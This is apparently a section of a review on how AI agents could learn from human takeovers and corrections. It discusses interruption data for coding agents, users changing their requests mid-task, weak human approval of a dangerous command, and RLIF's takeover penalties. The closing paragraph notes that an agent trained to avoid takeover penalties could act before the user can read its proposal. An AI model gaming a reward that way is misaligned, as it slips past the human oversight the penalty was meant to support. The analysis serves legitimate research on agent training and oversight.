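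### Interrupting an agent that writes code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on a much larger scale, from users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code. It reports how often users interrupt a turn, the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent run without approving each action. They may interrupt more because they check less beforehand, so a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent is doing worse.

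Most of these interruptions are probably not takeovers, because a user can stop the agent, type a correction and let it continue. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces the study's table of common reasons. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, in another 7% they had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they changed their request. Only the two 7% groups clearly involve a human taking over the work, and users in the second group may never hand it back. Anthropic used its own model to classify the sessions, so the percentages are approximate.

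The takeover rate is a poor measure of human involvement with coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that each user message led to about ten agent actions, so the agent took nearly all the steps. But people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

Users' knowledge of the task also seemed to matter. Hard evidence, such as passing tests, confirmed success in 15% of sessions with novices, compared with 28–33% of sessions with users who had at least intermediate knowledge. These records of use do not show what an agent would learn from being interrupted.

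Users' habits may have changed since. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in August 2026 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans stopped asking by default for approval of each action.

### When the user changes their mind

Suppose a user asks a web agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The agent selects one at step 11. The user then notices that it leaves at five in the morning, takes over at step 12, picks a later, more expensive flight, and hands back control so the agent can fill in the passenger details.

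The agent did what the user had asked. Yet Expert Intervention Learning would mark its last few steps as bad, and RLIF would give step 11 a reward of −1. HG-DAgger would train the agent to imitate the user's choice, and so to pick a more expensive flight when someone asks for the cheapest.

The learner can avoid this by including the user's wish in the state. If w is the original request and w′ is the new one, the takeover supports the comparison

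Q(page, w′, human's choice) > Q(page, w′, agent's choice)

The agent's choice may still be the better one under w rather than w′. But the learner has to find out what w′ is, and a click on another flight isn't enough to identify it, because the user might want to leave later, fly with a different airline or use a different airport. A short message such as "nothing before eight" would make it clear.

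In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents adapt to such messages. In 165 web tasks, a simulated user added, corrected or withdrew a requirement when the agent was about 60% of the way through. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, satisfied the final request within 30 actions of the message in 55% of tasks, compared with 13% in matching runs without the message. When the user corrected the original request, most models almost never satisfied the final request without the message.

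Those near-zero scores matter for training, even though the experiment involved no takeovers or training. An agent that follows the original request perfectly may fail when judged against the final one. A task reward based only on the final request would therefore penalise sound steps, as a takeover penalty would.

An unstated preference is harder to handle. In an example from Huq and colleagues' 2026 study, a user asks an agent to buy toothpaste and mentions a brand only after seeing the agent pick another. The user may have wanted that brand all along, but the agent had no way of knowing. Copying the correction could help on that user's next order, but buying the same brand for everyone would be a mistake, so the more general lesson may be to ask before choosing.

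### What a learner can still infer

The assumption that the human's action was better than the agent's applies fairly well to software agents, as long as the learner knows what the user currently wants. It is also easier to use with them, because a system like CowPilot shows the agent's proposed action before executing it and could save the proposal for comparison. But the assumption only holds if the user took over because they objected to that action. A user who is tired of waiting may click the same button the agent was about to click, and one who types in a password may just want to keep it private.

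With software agents, it is riskier to assume that the steps just before a takeover were bad. Users can often undo an agent's work, and in Anthropic's data on agents built with its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Stepping in late therefore does less harm, so some users will let the agent finish before they check anything. But if a user restores a document to the version from before step 8, that is much stronger evidence of where the trouble began than a fixed look-back window.

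Users can also edit the agent's work after it has finished, which gives the learner two versions to compare. This isn't a takeover, because the user doesn't take control during the episode. The parts the user left unchanged are weaker evidence than the edits, because users may accept flaws they notice. One participant in the Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably good enough.

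Even explicit approval can be weak evidence that an agent's action is good. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers supervise a coding agent and put one clearly dangerous command among the requests for approval. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but the result is still a strong reason not to treat every approved step as a good one.

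Machine-gated calls are easier to arrange for software agents than for vehicles. A car in traffic has to call early enough for the driver to react, while a web agent can usually stop on a payment page and wait. Magentic-UI stops and waits for the user before actions that may be irreversible. If the user then enters the card details and hands back control, the takeover is planned, so training should not penalize the steps before it.

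For the same reason, RLIF's rule of penalising every takeover is poorly suited to software agents. It would penalise an agent for stopping at the payment page and for leaving the user free to do the next step themselves. An agent trained this way could also avoid penalties by acting before the user has time to read its proposal.
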